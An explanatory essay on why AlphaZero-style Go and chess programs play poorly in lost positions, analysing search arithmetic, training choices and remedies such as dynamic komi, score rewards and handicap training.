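The sequence resembles AlphaGo's loss to Lee. In both games, the opponent played a move that the program had rated improbable, the program made a routine reply, and its evaluation fell too late. Each time, the program made the decisive mistake before it was clearly losing, so the games are good evidence that these programs can miss danger but much weaker evidence about how they play once the game is lost.

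### Counting mistakes when every move loses

The usual way to count a program's mistakes can't show whether it plays badly when losing. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, by Haque, Husna and colleagues, compares Lc0 and KataGo with perfect play in endings that a computer can solve. For chess, it defines a mistake as a move that turns a won position into a drawn or lost one, or a drawn position into a lost one, and it leaves out positions that are already lost.

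They have to, under that definition. Write V(s) for the game-theoretic value of a position and V(s, a) for its value after move a, both from the mover's side. The cost of the move is

V(s) - V(s, a)

A move that turns a chess win into a draw lowers the position's value by 1, and a move that turns it into a loss lowers it by 2. In a lost position, V(s) is -1 and V(s, a) is -1 for every legal move, so no move can lower the value. This measure therefore counts no mistakes whether a player gives away the queen or defends stubbornly for fifty moves.

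One could instead use a strong program's evaluations, which do differ between lost positions, but they mainly measure how large the opponent's advantage is. Stockfish might rate one move at -4 and another at -9, but the losing side needs to know how likely the opponent is to make a mistake that gives up the advantage, and the ratings are little help with that.

Two other measures still distinguish the moves. One is how long the loser can hold out. In chess endings with few pieces, a tablebase can give the number of moves to checkmate with best play on both sides. If one move allows mate in 8 and another delays it until move 25, a player who chooses the first loses 17 moves sooner.

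The other measure is how often the losing side draws or wins against a fallible opponent, such as a club player or a program with a very small search. One estimates this by playing many games from the position after each candidate move.

The two can disagree. Suppose a chess player in a lost position has these options, with made-up numbers:

| | Result with perfect play | Moves until mate with perfect play | Chance that the opponent misses the win |
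|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | loss | 30 | 2% |
| Move B | loss | 6 | 40% |

Suppose a losing player has two moves to choose from. Move A leads to a long ending in which almost any sensible move wins for the opponent. Move B sets a trap with only one winning reply, and against this opponent it saves the game twenty times as often as A. A is still the better move if defence is judged by how long the game lasts. That measure can even reward moves that look pointless. A player about to be mated can sometimes give up the queen with check to delay mate by one move, and a tablebase would count that as the best defence.

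Game length is a poor measure of how well a program plays when losing at Go, because players can keep placing stones after the result is clear. The closest substitute is the margin of defeat, but training only on wins and losses doesn't reward a program for losing by less. The opponent's mistakes are a more useful measure, though the result then depends on who the opponent is. A trap that catches half of all amateurs may never catch Lee Sedol, and no trap works against perfect play.

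Sadler's report on season 17 contains a rough version of the measure based on length. Stockfish and Leela played each opening twice, swapping colours, and White won both games in seven of these pairs. In those pairs, Leela's losses lasted 62 moves on average and Stockfish's lasted 134.

The difference in average game length does not show that Leela defends worse. Sadler attributes it to Stockfish winning by attacking the king, while Leela wins by slowly wearing its opponent down. The averages also count moves from the start of the game rather than from when the position became lost.

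A fairer test would start from lost positions and use the same attacking program in every game, with Leela defending in half the games and Stockfish in the other half. The attacker would have to be weak enough to make mistakes. Leela and Stockfish are freely available, so anyone with a good computer could run this test, but nobody seems to have published the result. Only DeepMind could run it with AlphaZero.

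## What in the algorithm would produce bad moves in a lost position?

Games and forum reports don't establish how badly AlphaZero-style programs defend, but DeepMind published the algorithm, so one can work out how it should behave when it is losing. Four things could make it play badly. The values of different moves can be so close that the network's first guess decides between them. The search can favour moves that only postpone a loss. It also assumes that the opponent will reply as well as the program would. Finally, the program may have trained on few hopeless positions. The first effect follows arithmetically from the PUCT rule, while the other three are inferences from the design. How much any of them contributes to bad moves in real games is unknown.

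### What a perfect player would do

Some absurd moves in lost positions are correct for the goal DeepMind set. When every legal move loses and is therefore worth -1, even a perfect player has no reason to prefer one to another. In a description of their training methods, KataGo's developers note that in the limit of optimal play, any way of choosing among optimal moves is as good as any other.

AlphaZero's values are trained to predict the results of games against itself, so they differ from a perfect player's. The user dfan made this point about AlphaGo Zero in reply to Bill Spight in *On the accuracy of winrates*, a 2018 forum thread. Leaving draws aside, a value of -0.98 means the program would win one game in a hundred against itself. If one losing move keeps that chance and another halves it, choosing the second is a mistake according to the program's values, even though a perfect opponent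 would win after either.

Go players had argued about this before AlphaZero existed. In the forum thread *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?*, Mike Novack objected to blaming a program for silly moves when a human would resign, arguing that even a 0.01% chance of winning is better than resigning. Wu, who publishes KataGo under the name lightvector, agreed about completely lost positions. But he thought that Go programs also played poorly a little earlier, when good active play would still have given them perhaps a 5% to 20% chance of winning. That corresponds to a value between -0.9 and -0.6 on AlphaZero's scale, and most of the bad moves that need explaining occur in that range.

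### When the values are nearly equal

Suppose the losing side has only two moves. The network gives the worse one a prior of 0.6 and the better one 0.4. The search makes 800 visits with an exploration rate of 1.25. To keep the arithmetic simple, each move's average value stays fixed.

Because each visit shrinks a move's PUCT bonus, the two moves' totals of value and bonus stay close together. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) describes the ideal division of visits as the one that makes the totals equal, and that condition gives the answer here. Write g for the gap in value, b for the visits to the better move and w for the visits to the worse one:

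g + 1.25 · 0.4 · √800 / (1 + b) = 1.25 · 0.6 · √800 / (1 + w), with b + w = 800

Since √800 is about 28.28, this becomes

g + 14.14 / (1 + b) = 21.21 / (1 + w)

For a gap of 0.20, the solution is about 705 visits to the better move and 95 to the worse. The left side is then 0.20 + 14.14/706, or 0.220, and the right side is 21.21/96, or 0.221. Smaller gaps work the same way:

| Gap in value | Bonus of better move | Bonus of worse move | Visits to better move | Visits to worse move | Move played |
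|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.221 | 705 | 95 | better |
| 0.02 | 0.034 | 0.054 | 411 | 389 | better |
| 0.01 | 0.039 | 0.049 | 365 | 435 | worse |
| 0 | 0.044 | 0.044 | 320 | 480 | worse |

The moves are tied at 400 visits each, where the bonuses are 0.035 and 0.053. If the gap in value is smaller than the difference between the bonuses, about 0.018, the program plays the worse move. This limit rises as the priors become more lopsided, and is 0.08 when they are 0.95 and 0.05.

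These figures assume values from -1 to +1. In the pseudocode that erenon reposted, the search uses values from 0 to 1, which halves every gap before it enters the formula. If the real program did the same, the limit of 0.018 would be 0.035 on the -1 to +1 scale.

Gaps this small are common near the ends of the scale because of how the network produces its value. AlphaGo Zero's network first computes a number u that can be of any size, then squeezes it into the range from -1 to +1 with the function tanh. The function is steep in the middle and almost flat at the ends. Suppose the network's u for the better move is 0.1 higher than for the worse one:

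- In an even position, the gap in value is about 0.10, and the better move gets 628 of the 800 visits.
- At a value of -0.6, the gap is about 0.07, and the better move gets about 575.
- At a value of -0.95, the gap is about 0.01, and the program plays the worse move.

Flat values could explain pointless moves in positions that the program considers nearly hopeless. They explain much less at a value of -0.6, which is a 20% chance of winning. AlphaGo's estimate seems to have been at least that high when it played its strangest moves against Lee Sedol.

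The arithmetic is the same near +1, where two moves that win with probabilities of 0.990 and 0.995 differ in value by only 0.01. If the riskier move has the prior of 0.6, an 800-visit search plays it and doubles the risk of losing from 0.5% to 1%. The losing side might have to choose between moves valued at -0.98 and -0.99, and the wrong move halves its chance of winning from 1% to 0.5%. PUCT treats a gap of 0.01 the same way everywhere, although it matters a great deal to a player with so little chance of winning.

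A longer search weakens the prior. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020), from DeepMind and Columbia University, derives this in general. The shares of visits approach the shares y that maximise

Σ Q(s, a) · y(a) - λ · KL(P, y)

The first term is the average value of the moves, weighted by their visits. KL(P, y) measures how much the visits differ from the prior, and λ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. λ is about C(s)/√N(s), so it falls as the search goes on. In its first match against Stockfish, AlphaZero had a minute for each move and examined about 80,000 positions a second, or about 4.8 million per move. By the end of that minute, C(s) has grown to about 6.8, but the limit in the two-move example has fallen to about 0.0012. The prior should therefore determine far fewer moves in a match than in training.

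Training can strengthen an arbitrary preference, however. KataGo's developers found that when moves have equal values, the search usually gives the move with the highest prior a slightly larger share of visits than its prior. The next network learns from those visits, so the move's prior rises a little each time even though the move is no better. KataGo counteracts this by flattening the priors at the root before each training search. Late in the game, this changes priors of 0.6 and 0.4 to roughly 0.59 and 0.41, which keeps the preference from growing but still lets it decide between equal moves.

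One could also shrink the bonus when the values lie close together. *Investigating Scale Independent UCT* (2025) recommends setting the exploration constant to twice the standard deviation of the values in the tree. It studies UCT, an older rule without a prior, and treats games scored -1, 0 and +1 as free of the problem because their scale is always the same. However, the values in a lost position may cover only a small part of that scale. If their standard deviation were 0.01, seen from one player's side, the constant would drop from 1.25 to 0.02. In the two-move example with a gap of 0.01, the better move would then get 768 visits instead of 365. The drawback is that errors of 0.01 in the network's values would also have a large effect on the search. *Variance-Aware Prior-Based Tree Policies for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) develops selection rules that account for how much results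 vary, but these rules also keep the prior.

Playing the most visited move causes another problem when the search finds a saving move late. Suppose that after 700 visits one losing move has 500 of them, and the search then discovers that a move with only 20 leads to a draw. Even if the saving move gets all 100 remaining visits, it finishes with 120 and the program plays the losing one. The DeepMind and Columbia researchers identified this delay as a weakness of visit counts. Their alternative computes the ideal shares directly from the values, so it would switch to the saving move. It beat AlphaZero's method on Atari video games and simulated control tasks, especially with short searches. It wouldn't change the result of the two-move example, though, because the ideal shares also favour the worse move when the gap is 0.01. According to Lc0's *Engine parameters*, a list of the program's settings,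 Lc0 stops examining moves that can't overtake the most visited move in the time left, which could make a late saving move harder to find.

The value that the program assumes for untried moves may also matter. According to Lc0's primer, AlphaZero assumes 0, a draw. If so, when every tried move averages -0.95, every untried move looks much better, and the search will try nearly every legal move once before it examines any of them closely. With 200 legal moves in a game of Go, that uses a quarter of an 800-visit search at the root, and a larger share of the visits at positions further down the tree where the same side is to move. In the pseudocode, however, untried moves start at 0 on a scale where 0 is a loss, so they look no better than the rest and the effect disappears.

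All this can be checked in Lc0, an open-source program with an option that prints the prior, average value and visit count of every move it considers. Collecting these in lost positions would show how often the most visited move has a lower value than another well-searched move. Nobody seems to have published such a count.

### Postponing the loss

A program that searches to a fixed depth can miss a loss that it has only delayed. Suppose White is about to capture a trapped bishop, and the search reaches just far enough to see it. If Black first gives a check that White has to answer, the capture happens two turns later and falls outside the search, so the check appears to save the bishop. On its next turn, the program may find another check that appears to work too. Chess programmers call this the horizon effect. It can make a bad position worse, because forcing moves often give something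 up. In Go, for example, a threat that the opponent has answered is no longer available later, when it might have been useful.

Conventional chess programs have defences against this. Stockfish, as Silver and colleagues describe it, plays out unresolved captures and checks before it evaluates a position, and searches further after a check. AlphaZero does neither, though Silver and colleagues thought some of Stockfish's techniques would probably improve it.

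AlphaZero has no fixed depth, so its horizon is blurred. Its search goes deep in some lines and stops early in others, and the network evaluates the position wherever it stops. Suppose the network rates positions at -0.2 until the bishop has gone, and at -0.9 afterwards. Among 100 visits to a quiet move, 80 might reach positions after the capture and 20 might stop before it. The average is

0.8 · (-0.9) + 0.2 · (-0.2) = -0.76

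If the search visits a check 100 times, perhaps only 50 of those visits reach the capture of the bishop, because it lies two turns deeper. The average value over all 100 visits is -0.55, which is 0.21 higher than the alternative's, so the program prefers the check even though the bishop is lost either way.

The horizon effect can produce delaying moves only if the network fails to predict the loss. If the network already rated the position at -0.9, delay would not improve the evaluation. AlphaZero trains its network on the final results of games, so the network should predict many losses well before they happen. The horizon effect is therefore most likely in positions that the network misjudges, such as those that lead to long sequences in which one missed move changes the result.

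Lc0's printout would distinguish the horizon effect from flat values. Under the horizon effect, the forcing move has a clearly higher average value than the other moves, and that value drops once the sequence has been played, whereas flat values are nearly equal across moves, so the priors decide. The horizon effect can also occur when the program's evaluation still gives it some chance, so it may be a better explanation for play between -0.9 and -0.6. That it affects AlphaZero-style programs in this way remains an inference, because nobody seems to have counted how often such a drop follows a forcing move.

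The training objective can also reward delay. In AlphaZero's chess and shogi training, games that exceeded a maximum length counted as draws. The limit in the pseudocode is 512 turns, counting both sides, so a losing player that held out until then scored 0 instead of -1. Few games can have lasted that long, so the incentive was probably small. Lc0's current settings encourage delay explicitly. Once the value rises above 0.80 or falls below -0.80, its search adds a bonus of up to 0.03 for shorter wins and longer losses. That setting may be why a recent version of Lc0 drags out a lost game.

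### An opponent as good as the program

A human player who is losing often sets a trap, a move that loses to one good reply but does well if the opponent misses it. AlphaZero cannot estimate how likely a particular opponent is to miss a reply. Silver and colleagues describe each search as a series of simulated games of self-play. The same network supplies the priors and values for both sides, and PUCT picks moves for both in the same way.

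Suppose a trap has only one winning reply and all other replies lead to a draw. The network gives the winning reply a prior of 0.6 and the others 0.4 between them, and for simplicity the search treats the others as a single move. If the search visits the trap 400 times with C(s) at 1.25, equal totals require

1 + 15 / (1 + r) = 10 / (1 + m), with r + m = 400

where r is the number of visits to the right reply and m the number to the mistakes. The solution is about 391 and 9. The average value of the trap is therefore about -0.98. Against an opponent who misses the right reply four times in ten, its real value is -0.6.

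The 0.02 that the search credits to the trap comes from the visits PUCT spends on checking inferior replies, not from an estimate of human error, and it shrinks as the search goes on. After 40,000 visits, with C(s) growing as it does in AlphaZero, the mistakes get about 0.5% of the visits and the trap is worth -0.995, so a longer search gives the program less reason to set the trap.

Training has the same limitation, because the network learns values from games in which the program plays both sides. If its copy always finds the right reply to a trap, the trap's value goes to -1, even if a human might have missed that reply. AlphaZero will value a trap highly when it misses the right reply itself, but its own mistakes are a poor guide to what an opponent will miss.

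The older Go programs that lightvector described made the opposite error. They estimated a position's value by playing it out many times with fast, weak moves. These playouts contained blunders that no strong player would make, so a losing program could choose a move that won whenever the opponent made such a blunder. According to lightvector, the further behind the program was, the more extreme the mistake it needed, and the easier its threats were to refute. He thought better move prediction had eased the problem without solving it, because a network trained on strong players' moves rarely suggests the silliest ones. The AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol 4–1 still used playouts alongside its value network, so the playouts may explain its strange moves in the one game it lost better than anything in AlphaZero does.

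We know from AlphaZero's design that it has no model of a weaker opponent, but only experiments can show how much this hurts its play, which depends on the opponent. Its assumption that the opponent is equally strong is about right against a program of its own strength, but may lead it to throw away good chances against a club player. Lc0 has a setting called contempt that simulates a rating advantage over the opponent, but the advantage is zero by default.

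### Games that ended before they were hopeless

AlphaGo Zero often resigned lost positions in its training games instead of playing them to the end. It resigned when both the value of the current position and the value of its best move fell below a threshold. DeepMind's software adjusted the threshold automatically so that the resigning side would have gone on to win in fewer than 5% of cases. It measured that rate by switching resignation off in 10% of the games and playing them to the end.

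Suppose 100 games reach the resignation threshold with 60 turns still to play. If the program finished them all, they would supply 6,000 positions from past the threshold. If it resigns 90 of them, they supply only 600. The network then has fewer examples to generalise from when it evaluates other positions past the threshold, and the search has done less to correct its priors there. If the values are also nearly equal across moves, those priors determine which moves the program plays.

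Resignation also removes comebacks from the data. Suppose the error rate is exactly 5%. If the program played on in 100 games that reached the resignation threshold, the side that reached it would win 5 and lose 95, for an average result of -0.90. With resignation, 90 of those games are recorded as losses immediately, and the 10 that continue contain an average of 0.5 comebacks, so the average result is -0.99. Each game's result labels every position in it, including those before the resignation. The network would therefore learn that bad positions are closer to -1 than they really are for the program, which further reduces the differences between their values. It would also train on only a tenth of the comebacks, the games in which the losing side found moves worth copying.

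Whether AlphaZero resigned in training is unclear. Silver and colleagues say that its settings were identical to AlphaGo Zero's unless they specified otherwise, and they don't mention changing resignation in self-play. That suggests AlphaZero resigned, as AlphaGo Zero did. But the pseudocode has no resignation step, and each training game runs until it ends under the rules or reaches the length limit. The pseudocode is only an outline, so it may have left resignation out.

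KataGo's developers believed that AlphaZero resigned in training. To avoid what they call "pathological biases in the training data", they made KataGo play on with faster searches when a training game is nearly decided, and they give those positions less weight in training. They mention no experiment that isolates the benefit. In Lc0, the people running the training can choose a resignation threshold and the percentage of games that ignore it. In the 2019 version, the default threshold was a winning chance of 0%, which in effect means never resigning.

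Even if every self-play game were played to the end, AlphaZero would get little training on some lost positions, such as those at the start of a handicap game, because they hardly ever occur in self-play. Playing these games out also would not show outsiders how AlphaZero plays in lost positions. In AlphaZero's first matches, DeepMind had it resign when its estimated chance of winning fell to 5% (a value of -0.9), so the games it lost contain little play from positions below that threshold.

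## What changes when the program is rewarded for score, speed or a fallible opponent's mistakes?

Programmers have tried to stop these programs from dropping points in won games and defending badly in lost ones. Most changed the objective, and some also changed the training games so that the program meets weaker opponents. The oldest of these remedies came before AlphaZero, because earlier Go programs had the same trouble in handicap games.

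### Pretending that the game is close

Pachi was among the strongest Go programs in 2011. It had no neural network and evaluated positions by playouts, as other Go programs then did. *MCTS with Information Sharing* (Baudiš, 2011) explains that such programs tend to choose easily refuted moves when they are far behind.

His remedy, dynamic komi, changes the komi only in the program's own calculations. Suppose Pachi is 30 points behind and loses 98 of every 100 playouts whatever it plays. If it scores the playouts as though it had 30 extra points, it wins about half of them, and a move that gains three points now changes the result of many playouts. When Pachi is far ahead, it gives the imaginary points to the opponent.

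Baudiš tested two main ways of setting the bonus. The simpler one starts at 7 points per handicap stone and falls steadily to zero at move 200, so with six stones it is 42 points at the start and 21 at move 100. The other adjusts the komi according to the program's win rate during the search, moving it a point in the program's favour when the rate falls below 45% and a point the other way when it rises above 50%. Baudiš capped the bonus at 30 points and withdrew it when the board was nearly full, so that Pachi could still resign lost games.

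Both methods helped when Pachi received handicap stones. When Pachi gave stones to another program, GNU Go, on a weak setting, only the method based on the win rate helped. With that method, Pachi also won 54% of quick even games against an ordinary Pachi, and 59% when each game lasted 20 minutes. The method mixes results calculated with different komi in a single search tree, but Baudiš found that this did little harm.

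AlphaZero cannot use this trick directly. A program that plays games out can count the score at the end of each playout and add any number of points to it, but AlphaZero's network predicts only the result, at a fixed komi. In the first paper on SAI, a later Go program, Morandin, Amato and colleagues point out that programs trained with a komi of 7.5 can't even be used with 6.5, which is also common in professional play.

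### A forecast for every komi

SAI's network forecasts the result for any komi. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, built the program on Leela Zero and trained it on a board of 9 by 9 points. In place of a single value, the network gives two numbers for the side to move. One is α, its expected lead on the board in points, and the other is β, which is larger when that lead is more certain. If k is the komi from that side's point of view, its probability of winning with x bonus points is

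1 / (1 + exp(-β · (α + k + x)))

Suppose the side to move is 6 points behind after komi and β is 0.5. Its chance of winning is 4.7%, and a move that gains a point raises it to 7.6%. With six imaginary bonus points, the same move raises the chance from 50% to 62%. This increase is about four times as large, so the choice of move is less likely to depend on the priors.

SAI could learn these numbers only from games with different komi, so Morandin and colleagues started about a third of its training games from positions partway through earlier ones. They set the komi of each new game so that the network estimated even chances for both players. SAI could then learn from lopsided board positions in which either player could still win.

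A setting called λ controls how far the search moves away from the real komi. At λ = 0 the search uses the real komi. At λ = 1 it averages the probability of winning over every bonus from zero up to the one that would make the game even. A second setting, μ, removes the part of that range nearest the real komi. When λ and μ are both 1, the search treats every position as even.

In the hardest test of play from behind, three strong networks played White against a much weaker network that was still better than a strong amateur. Black started with two stones on the board, a very large handicap on such a small board, and White had a komi of 6.5. At λ = 0, two of the strong networks won fewer than 5% of their games. At λ = 0.5, they won 12.0% and 22.5%. The third network did better than the other two at λ = 0 but did not improve. Raising λ to 1 brought no further gain, and the effect of λ was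 inconsistent across three milder handicaps.

Treating every position as even can greatly weaken a program against an equal opponent. Black starts slightly behind on a 9 by 9 board with a komi of 7.5, and the strong networks won 30% of their games as Black against themselves. When Black treated every position as even, it won 0.5%, and with a slightly milder setting it won 0.8%. But when Black used the milder setting only while its estimated chance of winning was above 50%, it won 26.8%.

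The best objective for a losing player therefore seems to depend on the opponent. A much weaker opponent will probably make mistakes anyway, so it can help to keep the score close and wait for them. An equal opponent makes fewer mistakes, so the losing player may have to risk losing more points to have any chance of winning.

When SAI was ahead, the new objective worked as intended. Morandin and colleagues had SAI (with λ at 1) and Leela Zero each play 200 games against the same weaker network. Two strong amateurs then judged 20 of each program's wins without knowing which program had played. SAI won by 16.0 points on average and Leela Zero by 6.3. The judges found no wasteful moves by the winner in 18 of SAI's games and 11 of Leela Zero's. SAI lost six of its 200 games and Leela Zero lost none, but the programs used different networks, so λ may not be the only reason.

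SAI also played handicap games against Oh Chimin, a Korean amateur of about professional strength. With 6 points taken from its normal komi, it lost one game and won the other by 1.5 points. It played both at λ = 0, so it came from behind by trying only to win, using a network that had trained on many different komi.

### Rewarding the score alone

It would be simpler to reward the score and ignore the result. A perfect player who maximised the score would also win every winnable position. Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues tried this on the 9 by 9 board in *Leela Zero Score* (2022), using much the same training process as for SAI. Their network predicted the final score, divided by 81 to keep it between -1 and +1, and the search preferred moves with a higher average score. They did not let the program resign. A new network replaced the current one only if it won at least 55% of 400 games,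 so they selected networks for winning even though the training rewarded points.

The score-trained program stopped improving after 1.4 million training games, about 1,500 Elo points below SAI's level after a similar number of games. With that difference, it should win about one game in 5,600 against SAI. It also lost 14 of 15 games to Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and one of the researchers. Metta found that it would not sacrifice a few stones for a better result elsewhere. In balanced positions, it played so aggressively to enlarge its margin that it lost games it could have won narrowly.

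The first SAI paper had predicted this weakness from the way the search averages scores. Suppose one move wins by 1 point 90% of the time and otherwise loses by 1 point, for an average of 0.8 points. Another wins by 30 points 20% of the time and otherwise loses by 5, for an average of 2 points. A program that maximises its average score plays the second move and usually loses. A perfect player avoids this because it knows the score each move leads to, but every real program has to average over uncertain outcomes.

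This was a single training run on a small board, and better settings might narrow the gap. Elo also counts wins, which the program wasn't trained to maximise. But it won only one game in fifteen against an amateur, and a program that was good at collecting points would have won more often than that, even without being trained to win.

### KataGo's compromise

KataGo still plays mainly to win, but it gets a limited reward for points as well. For a game that ends with a lead of x points (negative for a loss), Wu defines the utility as

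sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x - x₀) / b)

The first term is +1 for a win and -1 for a loss. In the second, b is the width of the board, and c was 0.5 for the first two days of the main training run and 0.4 after that. At the start of each search, KataGo sets x₀ to the network's predicted score. The second term therefore rewards a result better than that prediction, whether the program is ahead or behind.

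The arctan function levels off in both directions, so with c at 0.4 the score can't add or subtract more than 0.4. Near the expected score, one extra point on a full-sized board is worth about 0.013. A 1% chance of 200 extra points is worth about 0.004, less than a third as much as one certain point. If the reward grew in proportion to the score, that chance would be worth two certain points, and the program would favor moves with large but unlikely gains. The limit also keeps a small risk of a huge defeat from ruling out an otherwise good move.

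Even a bounded score reward makes KataGo play somewhat less safely. The earlier example was a choice between winning by 15 points with probability 0.990 and by half a point with probability 0.995. If KataGo expects to win by 8 points, the score term is about 0.19 higher for the bigger win, while the win/loss term is only 0.01 higher for the safer move. KataGo therefore chooses the bigger win, which doubles its risk of losing from 0.5% to 1% if its estimates are right.

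Rewarding KataGo for score discourages it from throwing points away when it is behind, since losing by 30 is better than losing by 35. The same reward can also lead it to avoid a good gamble. Suppose a trap loses 5 points when it fails but raises the chance of winning from 1% to 3%. The better chance of winning adds 0.04 to KataGo's expected utility, but the expected loss of points subtracts about 0.06. KataGo would play the safer move, although the trap triples its chance of winning. Human players who are losing badly often take such gambles, because they don't mind losing by more.

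The network also has to predict the final score and who will own each point of the board. These predictions help it learn because they show which part of the board it misjudged, while the result alone shows only that something went wrong. When Wu removed them in a two-day test run, KataGo needed about 1.65 times as much training to reach the same strength. That test measured the benefit of predicting the score, and rewarding the program for score could have a quite different effect.

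### Faster wins and slower losses

Chess has no winning margin to reward, so Lc0's developers used the length of the game. The network predicts how many moves are left, and the search uses this prediction to give a bonus of up to 0.03 for quicker wins and slower losses.

That bonus is small, but winning moves can differ in value by even less. In the earlier example with two moves and 800 visits, a full bonus for the quicker win would outweigh a prior of 0.6 for the slower one, but not a prior of 0.95. The bonus should decide more of these choices in a match than in training, because the longer search reduces the influence of the priors.

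When Lc0 is losing, the bonus can reduce its chances of saving the game. If two moves have nearly the same value, Lc0 will choose the one that holds out longer, even if the other sets a trap that a human opponent might well miss.

### Training against a weaker opponent

AlphaGo could already beat weaker versions of itself after starting at a disadvantage. In a 2017 question session on Reddit, Silver said that AlphaGo Master had beaten the version that played Lee Sedol while giving it three handicap stones, and that the Lee Sedol version had beaten the one that played Fan Hui with the same handicap. He warned against applying these results to human opponents, because "the networks were not specifically trained for handicap play". He also thought that self-play made AlphaGo especially good at beating weaker versions of itself. Even so, the results suggest that a program can recover from a bad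 start without special training if its opponent makes mistakes it can exploit.

KataGo trained on some handicap positions. In the run Wu described in 2019, Black got extra moves at the start of about 5% of the games, up to three on a full-sized board. In 90% of those games, KataGo adjusted the komi to make up for Black's advantage, so at most one game in 200 was a handicap game that White had to play from behind. This training could teach the network to judge a board with extra black stones, but it gave White little practice at coming back from a lost position.

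Nine stones is a far larger handicap than KataGo played with in that training. A commenter on Nordic Go Dojo's *Table*, an article about the value of handicap stones, tried some nine-stone games and called KataGo's estimates "patchy". KataGo estimated that White was behind even with a komi of 110 points. A few games by one player are weak evidence, and the commenter may have used a newer version of KataGo, but one would expect this result if the network had rarely been trained on such positions.

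Wu then added opponents of unequal strength to the training. In a small share of the games, one side searched up to eight times as many positions per move as the other, but had to overcome a handicap or an unfavourable komi. An extra input to the network indicated which side was stronger. Wu, writing as lightvector (2020) in *KataGo new run*, explained that the stronger side sometimes wins more than the position suggests, especially when the position is messy. The network can learn this and play more aggressively for the stronger side and more solidly for the weaker one. In a real handicap game, KataGo searches normally and only the input changes.

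Training against a weaker opponent, unlike ordinary self-play, gives the program a reason to set traps, because the opponent's mistakes appear in the training results and raise the value of a trap.

In high-handicap games, earlier versions started by invading all four corners at the 3-3 points, three lines in from both edges. The new network no longer did this, although it still favored the move in even games. Wu suspected that these early invasions settle the corners too quickly and make the game too easy for a weaker opponent. Players in the discussion admired the new style, but a few example games don't show how many more games it wins.

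The weaker side in this training is still a very strong player that searches less, so its mistakes may differ from those of a human amateur. The same network plays both sides, so the weaker side learns to avoid any trick that works too well. Wu later called this training's effect fairly minor. He had no hard data, but he believed that top human players were still better than KataGo at giving handicaps of more than six stones to much weaker players, because KataGo has no model of what people find difficult. To improve this, he would start by modelling human play. KataGo's *Extra Networks* offers a network that predicts how people would play, including in handicap games, and could serve as that model.

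Leela's developers have two similar tools for chess. One is the contempt setting, which works without retraining the network. The other is a set of networks trained for games in which Leela starts without a knight, a rook or a queen.

Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* describes how Leela plays such games against people. Leela avoids exchanges, even when this means retreating a knight to a worse square, and heads for pawn structures that few people know. Keeping pieces on the board makes sense for the side with less material, because it gives the opponent more chances to make mistakes. The examples were chosen to illustrate the style, so we can't use them to judge how often it succeeds.

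The post compares this with rock-paper-scissors. A player who chooses among the three options at random with equal probability can't be exploited, but also can't take advantage of an opponent's habits. Someone who notices that an opponent favours rock should play paper more often, at the risk that the opponent notices and switches to scissors. A chess program playing without its queen has little to lose by taking that kind of risk, because its position is already lost against perfect play, and a bad retreat may well make a human opponent more likely to err. A losing program's strange move can therefore be the result of good training.

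### How much of the bad play do these remedies explain?

SAI provides the clearest evidence that the objective causes some of the bad play, because Morandin and colleagues could change λ without retraining the network. With a heavy handicap, two networks won more than twice as often at λ = 0.5, which fits the idea that nearly equal values had made the better moves hard to identify. A third network didn't improve and the milder handicaps gave mixed results, so the objective probably matters most when a position is almost hopeless. Pachi's improvement also suggests that the objective contributes to bad play, but its playouts had errors that AlphaZero's network may not share.

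SAI also won some heavily handicapped games at λ = 0, when its estimated chance of winning was too low to guide the search much. Morandin and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that it won because its policy had learned good moves for such positions from training games that started partway through a game. If so, the training positions matter even when the objective stays the same, because the search follows the policy's priors when moves have nearly equal estimated values.

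We can't tell from KataGo whether a program defends lost positions poorly because it lacks practice or because it assumes an equal opponent, since Wu changed several things at once. KataGo's search rewards points, its training includes handicap games and continues after a side would normally resign, and some of its opponents are weaker. One could separate these effects by training copies of a program that differ in only one of these respects, then having each defend the same lost positions against the same weaker players. Lack of practice would be the better explanation if handicap games between equal sides were enough to improve the defence, and the assumption of an equal opponent would be if only the copies trained against weaker opponents improved.

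None of these remedies directly corrects a network's wrong evaluation of the board. AlphaGo's estimate of its chances stayed high for several moves after its mistake against Lee Sedol, and a reward for points would have helped little if its estimate of the score had been wrong too. If a network evaluates a dead group of stones as alive, its forecasts of the winner and the margin can both be wrong. Dynamic komi, which adjusts the score to make the game look close, then adjusts it by the wrong amount. KataGo has a score reward and more varied training, but adversarial policies can still beat it by leading it into positions that it evaluates wrongly.

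## How well does AlphaZero judge chess and Go positions that its own games rarely reach?

AlphaGo's developers knew before the match against Lee Sedol that it sometimes misjudged the board badly. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *David Silver*, Silver recalled that these misjudgments, or "delusions", occurred in about one game in five and could last for tens of moves. The team thought AlphaGo was otherwise far better than any human, so Silver predicted a 4–1 win.

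The team tried many remedies. In the Reddit session, Silver wrote that they had the most success by using less human knowledge of Go and relying more on self-play, though adding such knowledge was always tempting. *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, in Communications of the ACM, gives his account of a test on 100 positions that had produced delusions. Once trained, AlphaZero judged all 100 correctly, which Silver credited to self-play and not to any extra training on those positions.

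His explanation is that self-play exposes the errors. When the program loses from a position it rated as winning, training lowers its value for similar positions. AlphaGo Zero seems to have learned about ladders this way. A ladder is a chase in which one player keeps threatening to capture a group of stones while the other extends it diagonally across the board. Early in training, AlphaGo Zero sometimes played ladders out across the whole board, even when the rest of its play was sophisticated. In the games the team analysed, the finished program correctly read every ladder that mattered.

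The positions in the 100-position test were chosen because an older program got them wrong, so a new program could pass and still make different errors in other positions. DeepMind also doesn't seem to have published the positions. Silver accepts that correcting one error can introduce another. He argues that a program that can store every position of the game separately is still certain to improve, but AlphaZero can't do that and has to generalise.

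The positions also presumably came from AlphaGo's games, so they were probably the kind that strong players reach. A composed problem would be a harder test. A Reddit user called problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyōron*, a classic Japanese collection, the most difficult Go problem ever and asked whether AlphaGo could solve it. Silver passed on Fan Hui's opinion that it would, but gave no result.

### Positions that people find easy

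Zahavy and colleagues at DeepMind retrained AlphaZero and tested it on chess positions that players had collected or composed to defeat computers. Some came from Roger Penrose, a British mathematical physicist who argues that human thinking is not entirely computable.

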